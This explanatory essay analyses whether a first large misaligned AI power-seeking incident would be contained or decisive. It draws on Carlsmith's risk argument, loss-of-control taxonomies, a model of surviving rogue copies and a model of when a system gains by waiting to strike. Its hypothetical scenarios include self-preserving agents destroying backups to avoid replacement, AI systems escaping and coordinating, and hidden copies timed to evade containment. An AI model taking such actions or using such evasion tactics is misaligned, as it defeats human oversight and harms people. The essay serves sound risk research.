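# Would the first large AI power-seeking incident be isolated or already decisive?

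## What is the question, and where does the trillion-dollar threshold come from?

Some researchers think future AI systems could seek power against the wishes of the people who build and run them. In the worst case, humanity would permanently lose control of its future to these systems. This worry is usually called existential risk from power-seeking AI, and much of the writing about it concerns whether such a loss could happen at all. A narrower question is whether the first very large incident would be a disaster that people could stop and learn from, or the start of a takeover that nobody could reverse.

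Two invented cases show why the event itself might not settle this.

In the first, engineers at a cloud company discover that a customer's AI agent has copied itself to several thousand rented servers. It has taken money from corporate accounts and locked out the administrators who tried to stop it, and payment systems in two countries have failed. The engineers take five days to find and delete every copy. The agent had no accomplices and left nothing behind, so only a huge bill and an inquiry remain.

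In the second case, Tuesday looks the same, and the engineers again delete the last copy on Sunday. But other instances of the same model run software at power companies, banks and the security firm that led the hunt. These instances had planned to lose the copies, and they used the week to collect passwords while everyone was hunting for the copies. By spring they control so much that no government can switch them off.

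The damage on the Tuesday is the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether the incident is part of something larger and in whether people can still take back control. These are separate questions, since a coordinated takeover attempt can fail.

One marker for "really large" is a trillion dollars of damage. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) introduced it as one step in an argument that AI systems may permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation.

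### Misaligned power-seeking and APS systems

Carlsmith defines unintended behaviour as anything an AI system does that its designers did not want. He calls the behaviour misaligned if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading program designed to make money wrongly predicts a share price, it has failed but is not misaligned, because the mistake comes from a lack of skill rather than a problem with its objectives. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the firm than giving a poor presentation. Misaligned power-seeking is an active effort by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives.

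Much misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns, but in certain storms supplies only one of them. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system causes this harm using only the power it already had. It would become power-seeking if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted the engineers who came to take it off the grid. A power-seeking system can work against the people trying to correct it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is merely hard to clean up. The question of takeover therefore arises for this class of failure and hardly at all for others.

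The reason to expect such behaviour is called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well in pursuit of a faulty goal will usually have some reason to seek them. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might, for instance, produce systems that never consider such plans, although he thinks this would be a fragile safeguard in a system whose model of the world is good enough to predict their benefits. For some years the case rested mostly on argument, and Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, still reported no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems.

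The argument concerns only systems whose efforts would be worth taking seriously. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military or business strategy, or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
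- *Strategic awareness*: that model is good enough to predict what gaining or keeping power would let the system do. Such a system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person could.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans in this sense, but it models only the game. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for capability. He says the definition includes some systems that might pose little threat, even together, so an APS system can be capable enough to cause a serious incident and still have no prospect of winning.

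### The six premises

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold, so Carlsmith multiplies his credences (subjective probabilities) to get an overall probability. The last column gives the running product.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
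| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways after deployment are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
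| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically lowers the value of any future humanity can still reach. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith asks readers to hold it very lightly. When he put in his low-end and high-end guesses for the premises, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. (Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, came out at about 4%, mainly because he was more hopeful about remedies.)

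Carlsmith soon raised his estimate. In a talk at Harvard in March 2022, he said it was now somewhere above 10%, especially because he had raised his probabilities for premises 2 to 5, though he had not settled on new figures. He also worried that splitting the argument into several premises had lowered his first estimate, because someone reluctant to be confident about any single premise will reach a lower total by using more of them. In May 2022 he added a note to the original text giving his estimate as above 10%.

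### What premises 4 and 5 count

Carlsmith gives the trillion-dollar figure as an illustration of "high-impact", in a parenthesis beginning with "say", and does not derive it. A footnote specifies 2021 dollars. In an appendix, he reaches roughly the same 5% in three steps without using a damage figure. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced a version less than half as long for the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism*. David Thorstad, a philosopher and one of that volume's editors, takes the six premises from the shorter version almost word for word in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). The fourth premise there mentions only "high-impact ways" of seeking power, without a dollar figure.

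So the case for existential risk does not depend on the trillion-dollar figure. The threshold is useful because it marks a point on the way to disempowerment at which one can ask what happens next. It is a crude measure, though. Carlsmith says he has not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. Dollars of damage also measure harm rather than control, and a system can gain a lot of control before it does much harm. Carlsmith allows that it might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services.

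The word "collectively" in premise 4 means that damage from separate incidents can be added together. Suppose that over ten years three hundred AI systems, with no contact between them, each steal or wreck $4 billion worth of property while trying to gain power. The total is $1.2 trillion, so premise 4 is true, even though there was no trillion-dollar incident and the system that pushed the total past $1 trillion did no more damage than any other. One enormous incident or a handful of very large ones would also satisfy the premise.

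The phrase "in aggregate" makes Premise 5 loose in the same way. Carlsmith writes that catastrophe could come not only from one AI system taking over the world but also from the combined misbehaviour of many systems that never coordinate, with no single system or decision to blame. His concern is whether humans are excluded from power, however many systems hold it afterwards and however much they compete with each other. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are powerless even though no single human institution rules the Earth.

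Neither premise, then, is a claim about a first incident. They still imply something about what tends to follow large damage, and the arithmetic is short. Take premises 1 to 3 as given. Then on the 2021 numbers:

- there is a 35% chance that misaligned power-seeking never does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070;
- there is a 39% chance that it does, without disempowering humanity by then (0.65 × 0.60);
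- there is a 26% chance that it does and humanity is permanently disempowered (0.65 × 0.40).

If the damage passes a trillion dollars, there is a 60% chance that humanity keeps some power until at least 2070. That figure assumes the first three premises are true. Without that assumption, there is about an 8% chance that the damage passes a trillion dollars and humanity keeps some power, and about a 5% chance that it passes a trillion dollars and humanity loses all power by 2070.

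Nobody can redo this calculation exactly for 2022, because Carlsmith gave no new figures for the separate premises. As an illustration, if the probabilities of premises 2 to 5 all rose by the same factor, just enough to bring the total to 10%, the 39% and 26% would become about 41% and 36%. Large damage without disempowerment would still be the more likely outcome, but by a much smaller margin.

### Why 40%, and what the number leaves open

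Carlsmith gives his reasons for the 40% in only a few lines. A trillion dollars is about the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of permanently disempowering nearly everyone, and he does not think the first would inevitably lead to the second if AI capabilities grow slowly. But a world that has already suffered that much damage from misaligned AI seems to him to be in dire shape. It might start handling the problem well at that point, "but it seems far from certain".

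Carlsmith's comments on premise 4 partly explain this pessimism. He gives the premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because the systems may be too limited to do so much damage, partly because everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale, and partly because he expects a good number of warning shots first. A warning shot is a smaller incident that shows people the danger while they can still act on it. If the damage reaches a trillion dollars anyway, people have probably already failed to respond adequately to several of these. Carlsmith also expects the less responsible developers to use risky systems anyway, which puts pressure on the others to follow. He takes seriously the possibility that a huge loss might shock governments into action where small ones had not, but the weaknesses that let the damage reach a trillion dollars would still be there.

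Thorstad's main argument, by contrast, is that power being useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument for existential risk requires. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad directs this objection at the case as a whole, but it seems strongest against the step from premise 4 to premise 5, because a system could take enough money or computing power to do enormous damage without aiming to run the world.

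Carlsmith can partly reply by pointing to the words "in aggregate". If thousands of systems each want a moderate amount of power and keep what they take, humans could end up with almost none, even though no system aimed at that. But this loss would probably be gradual, with many separate incidents at which people could still step in. If Thorstad is right about what AI systems will want, even someone who keeps Carlsmith's 40% for the whole process has some reason to expect the first large incident to be survivable.

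The 40% is not the chance that the first large incident is already decisive. The second invented case belongs in the 26% branch if the damage is large enough to count. But so does a history in which the engineers contain the agent as in the first case, governments hold their inquiry, developers keep deploying much the same kind of system, and a more capable one takes over eight years later. In that history, people still had control after the first disaster and wasted it. The 39% branch is just as mixed, since it includes both isolated incidents and failed takeover attempts.

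The 2021 figures put a rough ceiling of 40% on the chance that the incident that carries the damage past a trillion dollars is itself decisive, setting aside takeovers that would be complete only after 2070. A decisive incident leads to permanent disempowerment, so the 40% already includes every such case. It also includes any cases in which people regain control after that incident and later lose it again, and the chance that the incident is decisive is lower by their share. Carlsmith does not divide the 40% this way, and his argument leaves open whether the event that makes premise 4 true also leaves people enough time to prevent the disempowerment in premise 5.

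## What separates an isolated incident from the start of a takeover?

Whether people have time left after a trillion-dollar incident depends on what the incident belongs to and on what they can still do about it. Three terms help to keep these apart:

- *Isolated*: the causes and gains of the incident end with the systems first involved, so containing those systems ends it.
- *Opening*: the incident is the first visible part of a coordinated or self-reinforcing seizure of power.
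- *Decisive*: humans can no longer regain control after the incident, whatever they do.

An incident that starts a takeover can be decisive, but the takeover can also fail. Some incidents are neither isolated nor the start of a takeover. For example, if one copy of a popular model misbehaves because of a fault that every copy shares, the incident isn't isolated, but no seizure of power has begun.

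"Decisive" is a strict term because it requires that people cannot recover whatever they do. In the cloud company example, engineers deleted every rogue copy in five days while the copies' accomplices collected passwords elsewhere. If a password audit three weeks later would have exposed the accomplices, but nobody ordered one, the incident was an opening one but not decisive, because people could still have recovered. They lost control later, perhaps on a day when nothing visible happened.

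An incident's cost doesn't determine whether it is isolated or the start of a takeover. Suppose an agent that manages storage for a cloud company learns that engineers plan to replace it with an older version. It destroys the backups to stop them, and thousands of banks and hospitals lose their records, at a cost of more than a trillion dollars. If no other system took part and the agent gained nothing that outlasts the incident, the incident is isolated. Now suppose an agent at a small software firm changes one line of a logging tool so that it no longer records what certain programs do. Repairing the line takes an afternoon. But if the agent changed it so that copies of itself at other firms could move money unseen, the incident is the start of a takeover attempt. The attempt fails if an engineer notices the line the next morning and traces it to the other copies.

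In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, rated scenarios by both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and could estimate the economic damage for 12. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The other eight were "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. The bounded range starts at about $1.4 billion in damage and would include an incident that did a trillion dollars of damage.

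This is weak evidence that people can usually contain a trillion-dollar incident. The 12 scenarios are the ones that writers have described in enough detail to estimate a cost, which may have little to do with which scenarios are likely. Stix and colleagues also found it hard to put a dollar value on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both ratings. Any expensive incident therefore counts as persistent on their graph, even a trillion-dollar disaster that somebody ends by unplugging one machine.

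### Five tests

One difference is how many systems share the motive. An agent may misbehave because of something specific to its deployment, such as a customer's strange instructions. But if the fault lies in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, every instance has it. If 40,000 companies use the model, deleting one company's agent leaves the same disposition in all the others. A shared fault does not by itself make the incident the start of a takeover, because the other agents may never encounter the circumstances that trigger it.

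Coordination between AI systems is one possible sign of a takeover attempt. Agents with the same motive can misbehave in the same week without any contact. Messages between them, shared money or a division of labour would suggest that they are coordinating, especially if one group draws attention while another works quietly. If they are, engineers who delete the visible group learn little about the rest. But agents can also coordinate on something small, such as covering up each other's mistakes, so coordination alone doesn't prove a takeover attempt.

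*Do gains lead to further gains?* If an agent steals $50 million and leaves it in an account, the damage stops there, but it can grow if the agent spends the money on servers and runs more copies of itself to steal again. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists what copies outside human control might use their resources to obtain: more copies, faster computation, better software around the model and possibly the training of more capable successors. This growth can also slow down, because the agent will probably rob the easiest accounts first and banks will improve their security.

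*Do copies survive containment?* *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes an agent that splits up its weights and hides the parts on many people's phones and computers. A small program monitors the news and restarts the agent when reports suggest that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, using a prompt the agent wrote before its capture. The plan is demanding because the agent would first need passwords for a great many devices, and it might run very slowly once restarted.

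METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, it concluded that these agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The finding applies only to agents from those two months and to a company searching its own systems. By its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

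One difference is whether people can still respond. They need working communications, software they can trust, staff who can run a power grid by hand, and somebody with the authority to order a shutdown. They may lose that authority first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once agents copy themselves across many organisations' machines, there may be no single party that can enforce a shutdown everywhere. But control has several layers, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. If a bank loses control of its agent, the cloud company may still be able to cut off the agent's servers, and if the cloud company fails too, a government may still be able to cut the power.

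Only people's ability to respond bears directly on whether an incident is decisive. Shared motives, coordination, growing gains and surviving copies show how far an incident reaches, but people can defeat even a far-reaching incident if they still have a working off switch.

### Kinds of decisive strategic advantage

People who worry about AI takeover often say that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because it cannot learn from a failure that kills or disempowers everyone. In his 2024 essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith ties this try to the first time AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. A system might have this advantage and never use it, or attempt a takeover without it and fail. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

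An AI agent has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other agent. Carlsmith roughly counts AI instances as a single agent if they descend from a common source and work towards the same outcome in the world, so ten thousand copies of one model may be one agent, but not if each copy pursues only its own survival. An incident of this kind could go almost unnoticed. A model might copy itself out of its developer's computers, earn money under false names for a year, and reveal itself only once it could no longer be stopped. Investigators who looked for accomplices from other developers would find none, but the model would not need them to take over.

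A group of agents has a *coordination* advantage if they would win by working together and are able to do so. The incident might then be an attack on a power grid during which the AI systems guarding the grid report that all is well. Carlsmith thinks this kind of advantage is harder to avoid, because people are likely to use powerful agents to restrain other powerful agents. If only agents B, C and D can restrain Agent A, the defence works while those three stay loyal, but all four together may be strong enough to take over.

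Carlsmith himself says that the conclusion does not strictly follow. The four agents may have no private channel to plan in. Simpler AI tools, ordinary software and humans could also do part of the guarding, and some defences may take far fewer resources than the attacks they stop. He still expects some group of agents to gain this advantage eventually if AI development continues unabated.

The two remaining kinds need no coordination. In a *short-term correlation* advantage, humans would lose if enough agents sought power within a short period, each for its own purposes. They are very unlikely to all start at the same moment by chance, but they may react to the same event. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power look newly worthwhile to many agents at once. So could the first agent's attempt. Other misaligned agents might see an opportunity in the disorder, hope for a share of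 the winnings, or fear that their own position will get worse if humans catch the first agent.

An incident that sets off others without any coordination could badly mislead investigators. For example, an agent might disable a payment network on Monday, and by Thursday five agents from three other developers might have taken over data centres in different countries. Investigators would find no messages between the agents, because there were none, and each case would look isolated even though the first had set off the rest. If these incidents kept triggering more, the payment failure would have been the start of a takeover, even though nobody had planned one.

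A *long-term correlation* advantage means that the same uncoordinated attempts would defeat humanity even when spread over a longer period. Carlsmith thinks this kind is easier to avoid than the short-term one, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt. If one agent escapes in January and another in July, people have six months to deal with the first and recover before the second. They lose only if each incident leaves them somewhat weaker and they never fully recover. Incidents that people could have survived individually would then add up to disempowerment, and it would be hard to identify the decisive one before the end.

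Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the ability to take over is a matter of probability. Successive AI systems may have better and better chances, with no particular day on which one gains a decisive advantage. So an agent might act on a 30% chance of success. The incident would look the same in its first hours whether the agent went on to win or lose, and whether it was called decisive or failed would depend partly on luck.

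One reader commented under the essay that humans could lose meaningful control without any AI system, or group of systems, gaining such an advantage, because competition might favour organisations that leave humans out of decisions. The objection seems right about what can go wrong, but the process it describes may involve no incident until very late.

### Costly or impossible to reverse

A taxonomy by Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, leaves room for this sort of loss. It starts from the definition of loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Under that definition, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher first separates the extremely costly cases from the impossible ones, which correspond to "decisive"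 in this report. A decisive loss does not have to mean extinction, since humans might live on indefinitely in a marginal position.

Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely damaging cases into adversarial ones, where an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, where control fails because of how many systems interact or how far people depend on them. For both kinds, he next considers how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure. He combines this with the system's capability in adversarial cases, and with how fast events move and how tightly the systems are linked in accidental ones.

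| | Not deeply embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, more capable | *Self-exfiltration window*: a system has just escaped and still depends on machines that people can identify. | *Rogue AI*: a sophisticated system resists control and has prepared for attempts to contain it. |
| Adversarial, less capable | *Nuisance rogue*: a system resists shutdown but cannot put up much of a fight. | *Swarm*: many modest agents copy themselves across cloud servers and personal devices. |
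| Accidental, fast | *Cascade*: AI systems set each other off faster than people can step in, as in a stock-market flash crash. | *Emergent dynamics*: systems across several kinds of infrastructure reinforce each other without intending to. |
| Accidental, slow | *Degraded oversight*: supervision has slipped, but people have a straightforward way back. | *Slow capture*: over years, people come to depend on AI and lose the skills to manage without it. |

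An AI can act against its operators without starting a takeover. A nuisance rogue does so but gets nowhere, so its incident can be completely isolated. An incident in the self-exfiltration window is closer to the start of a takeover, but people can still defeat it because the escaped system has not yet built up spare copies. Whether it ends in recovery or takeover may depend on what happens within a few days.

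If a thousand trading agents wrecked a market by reacting to each other's sales, newspapers would probably call it the first great AI disaster, but none of the agents would have tried to gain power. Such a cascade would not satisfy Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires misaligned power-seeking, even if it cost a trillion dollars.

Slow capture resembles what *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes as accumulative loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some trigger causes control to be lost. The trigger might be trivial. For example, a week-long failure at one AI supplier could show that nobody remembers how to run the ports without it. The loss of control would then have come mostly from the dependence that built up before the failure.

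Gruetzemacher rates severity separately, in three classes, by how much infrastructure the response has to restrict. Class 0 requires at most the disruption of a single data centre, Class 1 requires substantial limits on networks or computing, and Class 2 requires a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as power. Regaining control can be extremely costly in any class. This system separates size from recoverability better than a single scale, such as the five levels used by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. One of that scale's creators explains in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the incident, so a small but irreversible incident does not fit naturally on the scale.

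Whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible" also depends on how people have prepared. Gruetzemacher wants power plants to have physical shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass, and wants robots to stop working unless humans regularly renew their authorisation. With these in place, people could recover from an attack that would otherwise have been decisive. Judging whether an incident is decisive therefore requires looking at people's preparations as well as the AI system.

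### A simple model of surviving copies

Suppose a rogue agent is running as 1,000 copies, and responders trying to contain it delete 990, leaving ten. Let R be the average number of copies running a week later for each copy running now, including the original if it survives and excluding any that responders delete. After *t* weeks, the expected number of copies is 10 × Rᵗ.

| R | After 5 weeks | After 10 weeks | After 20 weeks |
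|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 26 | 67 |
| 1.3 | 37 | 138 | 1,900 |

The responders removed 99% of the copies in every row. With R at 0.8, the agent has almost certainly gone after 20 weeks, but with R at 1.3, there are nearly twice as many copies as at the start. A more thorough first sweep would delay this growth but not stop it. If responders had removed 999 copies and missed only one, R = 1.3 would still give about 190 copies after 20 weeks, a delay of roughly nine weeks. To reverse the growth, they would have to find and delete an additional 23% or more of the copies every week.

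The model omits chance, which matters when few copies remain. If the number of copies each one leaves follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 1.3, the line of a single survivor dies out 58% of the time, while the lines of ten survivors all die out about 0.4% of the time. Hunting down the last few copies is therefore worth more than the table suggests.

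The model also treats all copies as alike. The ones that survive a sweep are probably those that hide best, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at evading detection or earning money would outcompete the rest. If nine of ten survivors have an R of 0.8 and one has 1.3, the average is 0.85, which suggests that the population will die out. But after 20 weeks the nine have almost no descendants left, while the tenth has about 190, all of the kind responders are worst at catching.

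Cadotte (2026) proves in *Evolutionary AI Control* that a reassuring R can mislead in several other ways. One is that new copies may keep escaping. If the developer keeps running the same model and five new copies escape each week, then with an R of 0.8 the rogue population settles at about 25 instead of falling to zero. If the authorised population keeps growing and more copies escape every week, the number of rogue copies can rise without limit, even though each rogue line dies out. Deleting the escaped copies then contains the problem but doesn't correct it, because the model that produces them is still running.

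Different agents can also help each other. Suppose two kinds each have an R of 0.8 on their own, but every copy also enables the other kind to produce an extra 0.5 copies a week, perhaps by sharing stolen passwords. The combined population then grows by 30% a week, even though engineers who tested either kind alone would expect it to disappear. Changes in the responders' methods can have a similar effect. Cadotte gives an example in which either of two sets of rules would wipe out a population, but switching between them makes it double every generation. This could happen if each set stopped a different kind of copy and every copy left two of the opposite kind, so that the set in force always missed the living copies.

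These mathematical results about imagined populations show that such failures are possible. Cadotte says that applying them to a real deployment would require evidence about how its agents reproduce. Real growth would also meet limits. With R at 1.3, ten copies would become more than eight million within a year, and someone would notice how much electricity they were using.

Responders make a different kind of error if they track only an agent's active copies. Copies hidden on people's phones don't replicate while they wait, so the count will fall to zero. Responders may then lift their emergency measures, which is the signal the hidden copies were waiting for.

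Finally, the model tracks the number of copies but not what they control. Two thousand copies doing odd jobs to pay for their rented servers are mostly a problem for the police, but ten copies with administrator passwords at a national grid operator could be far more dangerous, even if R stays at 1 and their number never rises.

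## Why might the first large incident already be decisive?

Some researchers doubt that people will be able to contain a trillion-dollar incident. They expect AI systems to go from doing little harm to being unstoppable with hardly anything in between, so the first power grab to cause damage on this scale would be decisive. Three arguments with different assumptions support this view. First, there may be few levels of capability at which a system can do enormous damage and still lose. Second, a system that could foresee losing might wait until it could win. Third, a single shock might give many systems a reason to turn on people at the same time.

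### A narrow range of capability

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020). In his own example, an AI system about as smart as a very smart politician escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets no further than North Korea before people stop it. He thought events like this were implausible because he saw only a very narrow range between systems too stupid to do frightening damage and systems too smart to fail.

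The range looks narrower if its lower edge is higher. Kokotajlo counted only events that would change the minds of more than half of the people who still dismissed existential risk from AI. One reader replied that much smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling money or AI soldiers deserting, could make people take the problem seriously, and expected many of them. Kokotajlo agreed that a series of minor events could persuade people as well as a single big one. But small incidents like embezzlement could continue for years without showing whether a trillion-dollar incident would be survivable.

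Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, applied the argument to Carlsmith's threshold. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he suspected that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and he put premise 5 at 95%, where Carlsmith had 40%. He also remarked that a trillion dollars is no longer a huge sum and offered to use ten trillion instead, which further narrows the range of systems that could do that much damage but couldn't kill everyone.

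Soares gave two kinds of reason. One is that thinking may suddenly become much more useful even if its quality improves only slowly. For example, a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task, while the same amount of work by fourteen-year-olds might be useful. Developers might spend years taking AI systems from rat level to monkey level in some field, and then pass the important threshold in a weekend.

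His other reason is that the upper edge may be quite low. Soares thinks the main obstacle to wiping out humanity is being able to think well enough to do it. He thinks a system that understood proteins well enough could design microscopic machines that spread silently into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. It could earn money anonymously over the internet and pay people to do the laboratory work. If he is right, a system would not need an army or years of preparation to go from causing a disaster to winning.

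In his replies, which appear inside the review, Carlsmith was not convinced that capability has to jump. The first aeroplanes in 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. Word processors also improved version by version. He thought a system that could almost build such machines could probably do some impressive things already. Soares accepted that getting 90% of the way to a working design would let someone do a lot, but said it would not let them "90%-save the world".

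That answer seems to help Carlsmith more than Soares on the question of damage. A system that is 90% of the way to killing everyone with microscopic machines may be unable to kill anyone with them, but it could still be good enough at biology or hacking to do a trillion dollars of damage by ordinary means. If enormous damage is possible well before the sharp jump just below takeover, the range between enormous damage and takeover is wide, and the jump narrows it only if enormous damage requires the same jump.

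Carlsmith found the example of the children more convincing. He thought it plausible that a model with 10¹⁶ parameters would think much better than one with 10¹⁵, and that developers would go from one to the other in a single scale-up. He also said he was considering revising premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed in his first estimate.

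Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about the upper edge. Carlsmith said that stories of AI takeover get harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and more or less unlimited hacking. He thought takeover by persuasion, economic success or seizing conventional weapons needed more explaining. Soares thought the dangerous technologies were easily sufficient, and added hacking human minds directly and exploiting physics that people haven't discovered. Someone who doubts that a system could get any of these by thinking alone should put the upper edge much higher.

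How intelligent an AI must be to cause a large incident, or to take over, depends on what it can access and what people have protected. A storage agent can do a trillion dollars of damage by destroying a cloud company's backups without being exceptionally intelligent, because someone gave it access to them. Physical off switches at power stations would make a takeover harder, but they may do little about the damage a system causes in its first hour. Keeping separate copies of important data makes a costly incident harder to cause but may hardly affect a takeover. People can therefore widen or narrow the gap between the two levels of intelligence by choosing what to protect.

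An incident may also begin with a system that people could stop, but that becomes unstoppable within days. Soares expects a dangerous system to become more dangerous surprisingly quickly once people lose control of it, partly because it could improve itself. The escaped system would need enough computing power to do this, and would have to improve faster than people could cut off its access to that computing power.

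Carlsmith also doubted the picture of a single "big red deploy button" that people press without knowing what will happen. He expected developers to try systems out in limited settings, find out what goes wrong and take away access when they see problems. Any step could still be fatal, but its risk would depend on what people had learned from earlier steps. If he is right, systems will probably pass through the range while people are watching them, but not necessarily where they can do a trillion dollars of damage.

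### The argument in 2025

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answer "Maybe" on a page titled *Will there be warning shots?* in the online material to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it is hard to predict whether major events will raise more alarm about AI. They are much more confident about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. They think humanity has essentially already lost once a rogue superintelligence exists, and that such a system would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down in time.

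Some people see no reason why an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence should destroy a tenth of the planet, since a primate a tenth of the way to becoming a hominid did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. AI systems might show no unmistakably alarming behaviour while they are still too weak to be dangerous.

The comparison is evidence against the idea that damage must grow in step with intelligence, but it doesn't show that damage stays small until the end. Primates had very little effect on the Moon before they reached it, but humans greatly affected other species long before they had rockets. The question about the lower edge is still whether a trillion dollars of damage is more like reaching the Moon or more like hunting mammoths.

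Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a terrible disaster that people survive. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that decimates the population. This would cost far more than a trillion dollars, although it would be misuse by a human rather than misaligned power-seeking. They expect any clear disaster to come from an AI much dumber than a superintelligence. They are confident about what happens if a superintelligence acts, but that leaves open whether a weaker AI will act first. This position is more cautious than Soares's 2021 view that trillion-dollar warning shots wouldn't happen very often.

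They are pessimistic about surviving such a disaster mostly because of how they expect people to respond. In the bioweapon example, AI companies might say that the terrorist got around the safeguards only because the model was too dumb to notice, and that the solution is a smarter model. In his review, Soares had similarly called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and predicted that governments still would not ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or more lethal. He saw no reason to expect better of them with AI, where businesses have far more money at stake.

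Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling, but he expected a vivid enough disaster to get a different reaction. He imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a bioweapon. It kills 50 million people before governments stop it by switching off the entire internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could imagine bans on research after that, and countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing centres. Soares agreed that this particular event might change people's minds, but thought it was too specific to be likely.

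Of these two objections, only Soares's claim about the narrow target implies that the first large incident would probably be decisive. The other objection, that governments would waste the warning, applies only if they survive that incident.

### Waiting for a better chance

Kokotajlo added that even a system in the narrow range, where it can do great damage but can't yet win, would probably know this and wait rather than try something risky. The argument doesn't depend on the range being narrow, because if every such system chooses to wait, the range could last for years without an incident.

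A small model makes the choice clearer. Suppose a system has a chance *p₁* of taking over if it strikes now, and a chance *p₂* if it waits until some later date. Let *s* be its chance of lasting until then without anyone catching, retraining or replacing it. A failed attempt is final, and the system cares only about whether it takes over in the end. Then it strikes now only if

*p₁* > *s* × *p₂*.

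An AI system might have a 5% chance of seizing power if it tried now, a 60% chance if it tried later, and a 90% chance of avoiding removal until then. Waiting would give it an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, more than ten times its chance now. Trying now would make sense only if it estimated its chance of avoiding removal at less than about 8%. Even with a 10% risk of removal every month, it would do better to wait up to 23 months for the 60% chance.

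In this example, if the system waits, there is a 10% chance that people remove it before it does anything, a 54% chance that it takes over, and a 36% chance that it strikes and fails. An attempt after waiting therefore succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 5% if the system had struck at once, so waiting makes the first incident much more likely to be decisive.

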